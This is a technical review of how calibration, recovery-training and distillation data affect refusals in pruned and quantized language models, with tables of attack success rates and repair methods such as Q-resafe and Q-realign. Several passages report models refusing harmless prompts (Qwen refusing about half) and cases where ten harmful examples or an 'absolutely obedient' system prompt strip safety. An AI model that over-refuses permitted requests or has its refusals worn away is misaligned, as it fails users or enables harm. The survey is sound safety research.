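Xu and colleagues also tested calibration text generated by the unpruned model. Such text requires no outside data, and the model assigns it high probability. They compared their own method, IGSP, with two earlier ones. Self-Cal samples text from the model, and SGS filters such samples by predictability. IGSP prompts the model for each kind of text in turn, such as school mathematics problems, and then selects samples with little repetition.

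| Calibration text | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| Self-Cal | 46.7 | 64.8 |
| SGS | 44.3 | 64.9 |
| IGSP | 57.1 | 75.8 |
| Equal mixture of real texts | 58.8 | 74.0 |

*Percentage of original ability kept after pruning to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT.*

All three methods did better than C4, but IGSP did far better than the other two. When the researchers stopped asking for each kind of text separately, IGSP's score on LLaMA fell from 57.1% to 44.8%. Without those separate requests, a model apparently produces too few examples of some things it can do.

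The same may apply to refusals, since a model seldom writes one unless it receives a request that calls for one. Chhabra and Khalili built their refusal set for Llama 2 by asking the model harmful questions and keeping its answers, so the set was already targeted and self-generated. The same set also helped with Llama 3, even though Llama 2 had written the replies. Building such a set therefore requires a list of harmful requests and a model that refuses them, but may not require writing the refusals by hand.

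### Reasoning traces

Some contrary evidence comes from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed three such models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For quantization they used GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, first with C4 as the calibration text. They attacked each model with two sets of 50 prompts designed to subvert its reasoning, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies on a six-point scale.

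Compression often lowered the ratings. The researchers attribute this mostly to lost ability, saying the compressed models still tried to comply but failed to produce a useful harmful answer. As evidence, they report that the number of failed attempts generally rose, while refusals rarely did.

To check whether C4 had caused these results, Yang and colleagues calibrated GPTQ and AWQ again on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning from a mathematics dataset. Scores on a mathematics exam improved by about one point. They report that their safety conclusions stayed the same, including the pattern of failed attempts.

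This is evidence that calibration text matters little for some safety results at 4 bits, but it is weaker evidence about refusals. Yang and colleagues give no harmfulness ratings for the recalibrated models, so the ratings could have changed by several points without changing the conclusion. Also, neither C4 nor worked mathematics contains many refusals, so replacing one with the other tests whether reasoning data helps, but not whether refusals would.

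The general conclusion also has exceptions. On one set of attacks, GPTQ raised the 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rating from 2.92 to 3.54, even though its score on the mathematics exam fell from 46.7% to 26.7%.

### Several languages

A calibration set in English could protect refusals in English better than refusals in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports results consistent with this but does not test it. The researchers quantized three models using each quantization method's original calibration data, then sent them harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe replies for two of the models.

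| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

Quantizing Qwen with GPTQ barely changed its rate of safe replies in English but lowered it by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, so an English-only safety test would have missed the drop.

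The language of the calibration text is one possible cause. Another is that safety training in Korean and Arabic was weaker to begin with, which would make refusals in those languages easier for any disturbance to break. The test also had a separate category for irrelevant or nonsensical replies, so a fall in safe replies may include some garbled text as well as harmful answers. Separating these causes would require quantizing the same model several times, changing only the language of the calibration text.

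### Adding true statements

If refusals in the calibration set can protect refusals, true statements might protect a model's grasp of truth. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*. They took questions that often attract popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA and used GPT-4o to expand the questions and their correct answers into longer passages in the style of C4. They then pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity, calibrating on either 128 samples of C4 or a mix of 64 samples of C4 and 64 of the new passages.

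To measure the effect, they trained small classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether a statement it had just processed was true. With the original model, one classifier was right 90.1% of the time. After pruning with Wanda, its accuracy was 77.8% with C4 and 78.4% with the mixture, a difference well within the margin of error. Across four pruning methods and four kinds of classifier, the mixture improved average accuracy in only 6 of 16 comparisons, and nearly all the changes were smaller than one point. The model's answers to TruthfulQA questions became slightly more truthful, but those questions had also been used for calibration.

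Fu and colleagues gained more by changing the pruning method. They removed fewer weights from the layers that best separated true statements from false ones, and protected layers with unusually large activations. With these changes, the same classifier reached 80.8% with C4 alone.

This study also varied the size of the calibration set, combining 64 of the new passages with between 8 and 192 samples of C4. Accuracy at detecting false statements was highest with about 64 C4 samples, which gives the customary total of 128. The best size may differ for refusals, which might need more samples to cover different kinds of harmful request.

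### Whether the error formula is at fault

The weak result for true statements suggests that the calibration data may be a secondary problem. Standard methods minimise numerical error, and a formula that treats all errors alike could lose refusals with any calibration set. Several researchers have therefore changed the objective that the method optimises.

#### Contrastive alignment loss

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, kept ordinary calibration text and used a second model as a guide. A safety-trained model usually has a pretrained ancestor that lacks its safety training. Their method pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained one and pushes it away from the ancestor:

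*loss = KL(safety-trained ‖ quantized) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The method computes the first term over the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second over the 500 tokens on which the two full-precision models differ most.

Suppose that after a harmful request the safety-trained model gives a probability of 0.7 to "I", which begins a refusal, and 0.1 to "Sure". Its ancestor gives them 0.2 and 0.5. Leaving aside the restriction to 500 tokens, and with α at 0.75, the loss weights the two tokens as follows:

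*"I": 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.55*

*"Sure": 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.275*

When a token's weight is positive, the loss falls as the quantized model makes that token more likely. A negative weight has the opposite effect, so the method favours "I" over "Sure" more strongly than plain imitation would.

Wee and colleagues tested this with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. They calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no safety data, and measured safety mainly with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6. When quantized with the same text and framework, it scored 57.2, 58.0 and 57.5 under three objectives based only on imitation, and 60.1 under the contrastive loss. This is good evidence that the objective can affect safety even when the calibration data stays the same.

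The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers tried several values of α and several numbers of tokens, and 60.1 was the highest score in both searches. With α at 0.5, the score was 58.1, hardly better than imitation. For Qwen2-7B, the contrastive loss scored 66.8 against 66.5 for the best rival method. Moreover, multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a safe answer, not whether it will refuse a request. Wee and colleagues did find better resistance to AdvBench attacks with Qwen2-7B, but that result covers only one model.

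Unlike ordinary reconstruction error, the new contrastive loss is also not guaranteed to be lowest when the compressed model matches the original. Wee and colleagues argue that it is when α is 1 and the loss covers the whole vocabulary, but even then the loss falls without limit as the quantized model's probability for "Sure" approaches zero, because the subtracted term grows faster than the first. In their experiments with that setting, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Restricting the subtracted term to 500 tokens kept perplexity at 8.43.

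#### Critical weight protection

Al Hakim and colleagues left the rounding formula alone and exempted some weights from it. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects a loss on safety data, minus how strongly it affects a loss on general data:

*safety score = mean squared gradient on harmful requests − β × mean squared gradient on ordinary instructions*

A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. The researchers computed a similar score for fairness, added the two, and kept the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits. AWQ reduced the rest to 4 bits. The scores required 128 examples from each dataset, including AdvBench for safety. This is still statistics-only use because the gradients rank the weights without updating them.

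On a set of English instructions that a model should refuse, the attack success rate was 6.1% for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 6.0% with AWQ and 4.3% with protected weights. Protecting the weights had a much larger effect in the multilingual tests, where it raised the share of safe replies from 9.6% with AWQ to 66.1% in Korean, and from 24.7% to 89.1% in Arabic.

These last figures are hard to explain as protection, because the original model scored only 15.2% and 31.9%. Keeping some of its weights intact should bring a compressed copy closer to the original, so scores more than 50 points higher suggest that something else changed. The copy may have become much more likely to refuse in those languages. The researchers found that it remained generally helpful on ordinary instructions, but such a test could miss refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording.

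Protecting weights also takes more memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times that of a plain 4-bit copy. Protecting only 20% reduces the average to 6.4 bits. At that level, the attack success rate on the English instructions was 4.8%, still below the original's, but accuracy on SafetyBench was 73.8%, compared with 75.9% for plain AWQ.

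The choice of scoring rule made no consistent difference to safety. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their rule with one from Q-resafe, a method for repairing quantized models. The Q-resafe rule led to fewer harmful answers on one English test at every level of protection, but more on another.

#### Q-realign

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety to a model that has lost it through fine-tuning.

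First they took the safety-trained model from before the fine-tuning and ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless inputs through it. For each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates the two groups by their activations. They then quantized the fine-tuned model with a different goal for each kind of input:

*harmless input: make the layer's output match the output before quantization*

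*harmful input: minimise log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the probe's score for the quantized activations*

The second loss shrinks as the probe becomes more confident that the input is harmful. The method therefore moves the representations of harmful requests back into the region where the safety-trained model would have classified them as harmful. It needs no written refusals, because the probe supplies the training target.

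Q-realign's quantization step used 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in, produced harmful content for 44.2% of malicious prompts. After Q-realign at 8 bits, it did so for 8.7%, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test went from 48.3% to 47.8%. For Gemma2-9B, the harmful share fell from 67.1% to 4.0%.

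Ordinary calibration could not do this, because minimising reconstruction error would have favoured keeping the fine-tuned model's harmful behaviour. Q-realign also uses the data for more than collecting statistics. It learns scaling and clipping values by gradient descent over several passes through the data, and the contrastive method learns its transformations in a similar way. Both change the final weights according to a loss, although neither trains the original weights directly. Reviewers should therefore treat such calibration sets more like training data.

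Tan and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests in the calibration data. The harmful score was 8.7% with 75% harmful requests and 15.8% with 50%, while accuracy on the knowledge test was almost the same. With 100%, there was no harmless text to preserve the model's normal behavior, and the model produced incoherent replies that counted as safe. The mixture of texts mattered more under the changed objective because each kind of text now served a different purpose.

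#### A repair without new calibration data

Chhabra and Khalili tried a further approach, which leaves both the calibration set and the pruning formula unchanged. After pruning, they edited the weights of one layer to strengthen the original model's refusal direction, r:

*new weights = W + α × r rᵀ W*

The edit is made after pruning and needs only the prompts used to find the direction. For the Llama 2 copy calibrated on Alpaca, it cut the success rate of suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, close to the 13% for the copy calibrated on refusals. For Llama 3, it cut the rate only from 13% to about 11%, compared with 4% for the copy calibrated on refusals, so it did not make up for the choice of calibration text in that model.

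## Choosing data to retrain a compressed model

When compression does more damage than a good calibration set can prevent, developers often retrain the model. This makes the choice of data riskier, because training on a set of conversations can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse, while ordinary calibration can only help preserve what the original model did.

The training can happen after compression, as in recovery training, or during it. In quantization-aware training, the model learns while the software rounds its weights. Some quantization methods also include a fine-tuning step.

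### How a model trains with rounded weights

Rounding gets in the way of gradient descent, because a small change to a weight can vanish the next time the software rounds it. The output of a rounding function is also flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, describe the usual solution. The software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and repeats four steps:

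1. Round the weights.
2. Run some training text through the rounded model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, an approximation known as the straight-through estimator.
4. Apply the update to the full-precision copy.

If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.44 rounds to 0.4. If each update adds 0.004 to the full-precision copy of the weight, the rounded weight stays at 0.4 for two updates and becomes 0.5 after the third, when the copy reaches 0.452. Unlike in GPTQ, the training loss determines which way the weight moves.

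Large developers use quantization-aware training for their own releases. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google made 4-bit and 8-bit versions of its models with about 5,000 steps of this training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes starting earlier, by rounding much of the model to 4 bits during post-training. During reinforcement learning, the model generated its practice replies with the same 4-bit weights that users would later run, so any training on refusals at that stage took place with the rounding already applied.

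### Training on the text or on the original model's probabilities

How much the data can change a model's behaviour depends on the loss. Standard quantization-aware training rewards the model for predicting the text. Quantization-aware distillation rewards it for matching the original model's probabilities:

*training on the text: loss = −log q(next token in the text)*

*distillation: loss = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))*

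Here p is the original model's probability and q is the compressed model's. Suppose that after a harmful request, the original model gives a probability of 0.9 to "I", which begins a refusal, and 0.1 to "Sure", but the training text continues with "Sure". The first loss is lowest when the compressed model gives "Sure" a probability of 1. The second is lowest when it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1, as the original did. Distillation uses the text only as context for comparing the two models.

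Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, measured the difference on a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model at 4 bits. They trained it on about 0.3 billion tokens from its own fine-tuning data and tested it on 5,000 held-out samples.

| Version | Divergence from the original | Loss on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.408 |
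| 4 bits, trained on the text | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| 4 bits, distilled from the original | 0.004 | 0.416 |

The model trained on the text had exactly the same loss on it as the original, but its probabilities were far from the original's. A developer who looked only at the loss would have thought the training had restored the model.

The difference also appeared in test scores. AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, solved 63.5% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, and 58.7% after calibration-based rounding to 4 bits. Training on the text lowered this to 46.1%, while distillation raised it to 62.0%. The text came from a stage before the reinforcement learning, so training on it apparently undid some of what the model had learned since. It could presumably also weaken refusals that a model learned late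 in its development. The two losses gave similar results in a vision-language model with a single stage of fine-tuning.

Xin and colleagues also found that the choice of text made little difference to distillation. AceReason recovered as much mathematical ability when they used only programming data as when they used both programming and mathematics. It still scored 60.0% on the contest problems when they used random tokens. They tested mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, but not refusals, so it is plausible but unproven that the choice of text matters as little for recovering refusals.

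### Ten harmful examples

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested how training data affects the safety of quantized models. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with three methods that involve fine-tuning:

- **AQLM** quantizes the model and then fine-tunes it.
- **LLM-QAT** is quantization-aware training of all the weights.
- **QLoRA** rounds the model and trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights.

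The three datasets contained ten examples each. The benign set came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The directly harmful set paired harmful requests from AdvBench with harmful replies. The indirectly harmful set contained no openly toxic text but trained the model to obey every instruction.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on AdvBench requests after 4-bit quantization. Before quantization, the rates were 0.3% for Llama 2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

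| Model | Method | Benign | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 2 | LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 | QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma | AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma | LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemma | QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

The data mattered far more than the number of bits. Using 8 bits instead of 4 lowered AQLM's rates for Llama 2 by only 1 to 2 points, while replacing the benign set with the directly harmful one raised its 4-bit rate by 59 points.

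### Why this says little about calibration

The data affected only the methods that fine-tune on it, so these figures don't show that ten bad examples in any calibration set can ruin a model's safety. Chen and colleagues encourage that broader reading by calling all the data in their experiment "calibration datasets".

AWQ was the only method the researchers tested that uses calibration text just to collect statistics. They did not vary that text, but classed AWQ as having no dataset and gave it the same score in all three columns. Their experiment therefore does not show how ten harmful examples would affect a model when the calibration text is used only for statistics. Such examples should not teach the model to comply, because AWQ measures its error against the original model.

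AWQ's score of 42.4% for Llama 2 is also not comparable with the others, because the researchers measured it under an attack that changes the sampling settings. The original model already answered 18% to 30% of requests under such attacks. Elsewhere, the researchers give AWQ's 4-bit rate as 17.4%, close to the rates for AQLM and LLM-QAT with benign data.

In a control experiment in the appendix, the researchers fine-tuned the unquantized Llama 2 on ten directly harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. This increase was 58% to 70% as large as those they found with the three quantization methods. With 100 harmful examples, the unquantized model reached 80.3%, close to AQLM's 81.9% but below QLoRA's 95.7%. Fine-tuning alone thus explains most of the harm, though quantization may have added to it.

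The benign set matters most to a well-meaning developer, but it has no such control. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase from 0.3% to 16.9% or more came from rounding and how much from training on harmless conversations.

### Problems with the reported figures

The tests also differed between datasets. Models trained on the indirectly harmful set received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each request, to be "absolutely obedient". The other models received a milder instruction to carry out users' requests. The jump from 18.5% to 75.5% for AQLM therefore reflects a change in the test as well as in the data.

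The text of the study disagrees with its own tables and appendix in several places:

- For LLM-QAT on Llama 2 with directly harmful data, the table gives 71.2% and the text 83.7%. Directly harmful data is less damaging than indirectly harmful data in the table, but slightly more damaging in the text.
- For AQLM on Gemma with directly harmful data, the table gives 55.4% and the text 67.3%.
- The benign set is ten conversations in one description and a full pass through UltraChat in another.
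- The rank of the adapter, which sets how many weights it adds, is 2,048 in the main text and 128 in the appendix.

The main pattern holds despite these discrepancies, since the rate after training on harmful data is above 50% in every version of the figures. The result for benign data is harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the training set. If ten ordinary conversations raised the rate to 42.3%, even a tiny recovery set would need careful checking, but a similar rise after training on a very large collection would be less surprising.

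Chen and colleagues also conclude that quantization-aware training generally preserves safety better than quantization after training, provided the data is benign. This conclusion relies partly on AWQ's score under attack, and QLoRA's 42.3% is evidence against it. Al Hakim and colleagues reviewed earlier work and came to nearly the opposite view, that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, while the evidence on quantization after training is mixed.

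### How Q-resafe repairs a quantized model

The same researchers developed a repair, also called Q-resafe, which uses the original model as the standard of good behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Send each prompt in a dataset to both the original model and the quantized one.
2. Label the original model's reply as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected.
3. Score every weight by its size multiplied by the size of its gradient, and select the top-scoring share, 60% by default.
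4. Train on the labelled pairs, updating only the selected weights, and choose the weights again every 1,000 steps.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses this loss:

*loss = −log σ(β × [log(q(preferred) / q₀(preferred)) − log(q(rejected) / q₀(rejected))])*

Here q₀ is the probability that the quantized model gave a reply before the repair, and q is the reply's current probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.01. At the start q equals q₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

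If the original model refuses a request and the quantized model answers it, training on that pair of replies teaches the quantized model to refuse. But the original model's reply is treated as the better one even when it is harmful, because the replies themselves are not evaluated. The repair therefore depends on the original model behaving well on the chosen prompts.

The researchers compared Q-resafe with ordinary fine-tuning and with standard DPO on 4-bit copies of Llama 2, using prompts from Alpaca.

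| Repair | Attack success rate, LLM-QAT copy | Attack success rate, QLoRA copy | GPU hours, LLM-QAT copy | GPU hours, QLoRA copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.4% | 26.9% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard DPO | 1.5% | 2.4% | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Models trained with standard DPO were as safe as those trained with Q-resafe, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from training on preferences. Q-resafe updates only some of the weights, which mainly saved time.

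Chen and colleagues updated only the safety-critical weights in order to protect the model's usefulness, but their results give little support for that reason. In a test with UltraChat prompts, updating every weight took 2.1 GPU hours and gave an attack success rate of 1.6% and a chat quality score of 7.3 out of 10. Updating 60% of the weights took 1.2 hours and gave an attack success rate of 1.8% and a quality score of 7.1. Updating 20% took half an hour, but the attack success rate was 13.9% and the quality score was 6.6.

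The choice of prompts also affected the repair. Q-resafe left 4-bit Llama 2 at 13.5% with the directly harmful set and at 1.8% with benign prompts. Methods that fine-tuned on the same harmful set reached 71% to 85%.

The researchers measured usefulness with two general chat benchmarks and did not test for over-refusal, which could account for some of the fall in attack success.

For AWQ, they kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits instead of doing any training. In one of the sampling attacks, this lowered the rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 25.1%. Tan and colleagues' Q-realign also leaves the original weights untrained. It takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model.

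### What a recovery mixture restores

Q-resafe starts from a model that no longer refuses some requests it used to refuse. Recovery training is more often meant to restore general ability, and its data is usually chosen for that purpose.

*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compares several kinds of text for retraining very heavily quantized models to recover lost performance. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the average score on seven question-answering tests stayed between 63.6% and 64.4% whichever kind was used. But the score on school mathematics was 45.3% with web text and 63.3% with reasoning text, and the score on a programming test was 17.7% with web text and 32.9% with code. A mixture, which gave 56.9% in mathematics and 29.3% in programming, would be the better choice if all abilities matter equally.

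These runs used the original model's probabilities as targets, so the choice of text can still matter with distillation. It may have mattered more here than it did for Xin and colleagues because compression to about 2 bits leaves much more damage to repair than compression to 4.

Refusals could depend on the mixture of retraining data, just as mathematics and programming do. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, provide evidence from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed whole blocks of layers from each model, choosing those that changed their input least. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost 2 of 16 blocks, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28.

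The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Their performance on mathematics and function calling (producing correctly formatted commands for other software) fell almost to zero.

The researchers then built six pools of recovery data, one each for structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions. The safety pool contained both harmful and ordinary requests. The unpruned model wrote the answers for every pool. The researchers kept only correct or valid answers for four of the skills, but they describe no such check for safety.

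They compared three ways of dividing a budget of 1 million training tokens:

- **Uniform** gives every pool the same number of tokens.
- **Damage-proportional** gives more tokens to the abilities that pruning damaged most.
- **Planned** uses 21 short trial runs to predict which division will restore the most ability.

If the 1,000,000 tokens are divided into six equal parts, about 167,000 are for safety. The full run used roughly 3,800 to 5,900 training sequences, so this is about 640 to 990 examples if safety examples are of average length. Only some of them are refusals.

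The damage-proportional rule allocated much less data to safety, about 5% to 6%, or 46,000 to 64,000 tokens, going by the published damage scores. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused after recovery.

| Model | Uniform: unsafe prompts | Uniform: harmless prompts | Damage-proportional: unsafe prompts | Damage-proportional: harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 | 16 | 79 | 15 |
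| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99 | 59 | 68 | 9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75 | 21 | 73 | 19 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79 | 16 | 75 | 12 |

*The figures for unsafe prompts follow from the published safety scores and may be off by about two points.*

Reducing the share of safety data to about a third made little difference for SmolLM2 and OLMo, but a large one for Qwen. Qwen had lost the largest share of its blocks. It was also unusual before pruning, when it refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on the uniform mixture restored both behaviors. Qwen still refused 52% of harmless prompts when trained for 4.48 million tokens instead of 1 million.

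The planned mixture for Qwen contained no safety tokens at all. The resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

The planner could make this choice because it used a single safety score, the average of two rates:

*safety score = (share of unsafe prompts refused + share of harmless prompts answered) / 2*

*original Qwen: (0.97 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.73*

*Qwen after the planned mixture: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72*

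By this score, recovery training had restored almost all of Qwen's safety, although the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts. Dhoka and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting both rates.

Each rate in these results comes from 100 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies. They did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. All the data was in English. Larger models may recover differently.

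### How much safety data to include

The Qwen results suggest that a recovery mixture should contain some safety data. They don't show what share is best, because the shares of the other pools changed whenever the safety share did.

Adding even a small number of refusals to the training data can reduce harmful replies. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) added 47 refusal examples, repeated five times, to harmless data used to train models to summarize text. This lowered the rate of harmful replies in Korean by 5.6 points without reducing the quality of the summaries, but the models also refused more harmless requests. The models were not compressed, and the examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the benefit may be smaller for compressed models or on other tests.

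How a developer uses the examples also matters. In another of the study's experiments, using the refusals to correct the training updates, a method called SafeGrad, led to about 5 points less over-refusal in English than mixing the same refusals into the data.

Someone preparing a recovery mixture could start with the uniform share of about one sixth, then try a smaller share and compare refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. If the original model already refuses too much, adding alarmingly worded but harmless requests with helpful answers should work better than removing the safety data, though none of these studies tested this.

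### Who writes the target answers

A developer can use the answers that come with a dataset or have the uncompressed model write new ones. *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) was an early demonstration of the second approach, which preserved more of a pruned model's quality than ordinary fine-tuning did. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), the uncompressed model's answers also beat the dataset's at every level of pruning tested. Using ten times as many raised the share of ability kept on generative tasks only from 46.8% to 48.0%. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) reports that 10,000 samples written by the model restored a 2-bit copy about as well as a curated dataset did.

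The choice of retraining data can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) loaded Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits and trained adapters on two collections of harmless questions, using either the collections' answers or answers the model had written. Over five training runs for each version, the model gave far fewer harmful replies to 440 unsafe requests when trained on its own answers. On one collection, this training even made the model slightly safer at first.

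The questions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the answers. A model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so training on them should change those weights less.

Self-written answers also carry over the model's faults, as Qwen's over-refusal showed. *GR-SAP* (2026) had Llama 3 write both harmful requests and replies, and the model sometimes complied with the requests. The paper used a separate safety model to find these replies and had them rewritten as refusals, which gave better safety results than deleting them.

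A developer still has to check what the safety model flags. One of the study's examples is a request to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider legitimate. Replacing too many answers to such requests with refusals could make over-refusal worse.

The uncompressed model is usually a better source of answers for retraining than an unrelated dataset, provided that someone checks its replies to both harmful and harmless requests. If memory allows, training on its full output probabilities should keep the compressed model closer to the original than training on its answers alone. Google's engineers used this kind of target for Gemma 3.

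### Which parameters to train

Recovery training can update all of a model's weights, a few layers, or only small adapters. Dhoka and colleagues compared adapters on every block with full training of the last three blocks, using the same uniform mixture and 1 million tokens. The two methods did about equally well on Llama. On the other three models, the average share of ability kept was 5 to 18 percentage points lower with last-block training than with adapters, a larger gap than any between their data mixtures.

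It is less clear which option is best for refusals. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models retrained on benign data had an attack success rate of 16.9% with LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights, and 42.3% with QLoRA, which trains adapters. But the two methods also quantize the model differently, so the adapters may not be the cause of the higher rate. Q-resafe also trains adapters and reached 1.8%, which suggests that the training target can matter more than the number of trainable weights.

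A short trial can help a developer decide. Dhoka and colleagues ran one 300,000-token trial for each option and, judging by average ability, identified the better option for all four models. Before paying for the full run, a developer could also test how each trial model responds to harmful and harmless requests, at little extra cost.

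## Choosing a distillation corpus

In recovery training, the student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher. In most other distillation, the teacher is a separate, larger model, and the student may already have safety training. Developers usually choose the corpus to teach mathematics, programming or general instruction following, but the choice can also affect whether the student still refuses harmful requests.

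### Three ways to distil

The simplest distillation method trains the student to predict the teacher's answers to a set of prompts. It needs only text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose developer keeps its token probabilities private.

If the teacher's probabilities are available, developers can train the student to match them at every position in a fixed text. The loss is forward KL, the same distillation loss used in recovery training, with p as the teacher's probability and q as the student's. Developers often also train the student to predict the text itself.

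In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer during training, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token along the way. The student can then receive corrections for mistakes that the teacher would never make. Many developers use reverse KL here, which swaps the two models:

*reverse KL = sum over all tokens of q(token) × log(q(token) / p(token))*

According to *PolicyAlign* (2026), it suits safety training because the student doesn't need to reproduce every acceptable answer but should give little probability to unsafe ones.

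Reverse KL can be slow to teach a behaviour that the student has almost lost. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derived how strongly each loss raises a token's score:

*forward KL: p(token) − q(token)*

*reverse KL: q(token) × [log(p(token) / q(token)) + reverse KL over all tokens]*

Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to "I", which begins a refusal, and 0.1 to "Sure", while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. Forward KL raises the student's score for "I" with a strength of 0.899. Reverse KL raises it with a strength of 0.001 × (6.80 + 2.29), or about 0.009, which is roughly a hundredth as much. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this pattern by teaching a model unfamiliar programming interfaces rather than refusals.

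### What the corpus controls

| Procedure | Who writes the answers | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher answers | The teacher | Prompts, teacher, filter for the answers, prompt template |
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | The teacher, or the authors of an existing dataset | The same four things |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | Prompts, teacher, prompt template |

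The prompt template is the format that surrounds each request, including any chat markers.

A filter can remove the examples that a student model most needs. The developers of SafeChain, a safety dataset for reasoning models, sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that a model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing, while one it answers safely 50% of the time has a 3% chance. The filter therefore favours prompts that the model already answers safely. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied this filter to answers from Qwen3-8B and trained the same model on what remained. The combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal, where lower is better, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

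### Why a safe teacher may not produce a safe student

A student is trained only on its teacher's responses to the prompts in the corpus. If none of the prompts is harmful, the student gets no examples of the refusals that the teacher learned in safety training. Training the student to give more helpful answers can also alter weights that its existing refusals depend on. The student may pick up traits of the teacher that don't appear in the text, a separate problem that the next section covers.

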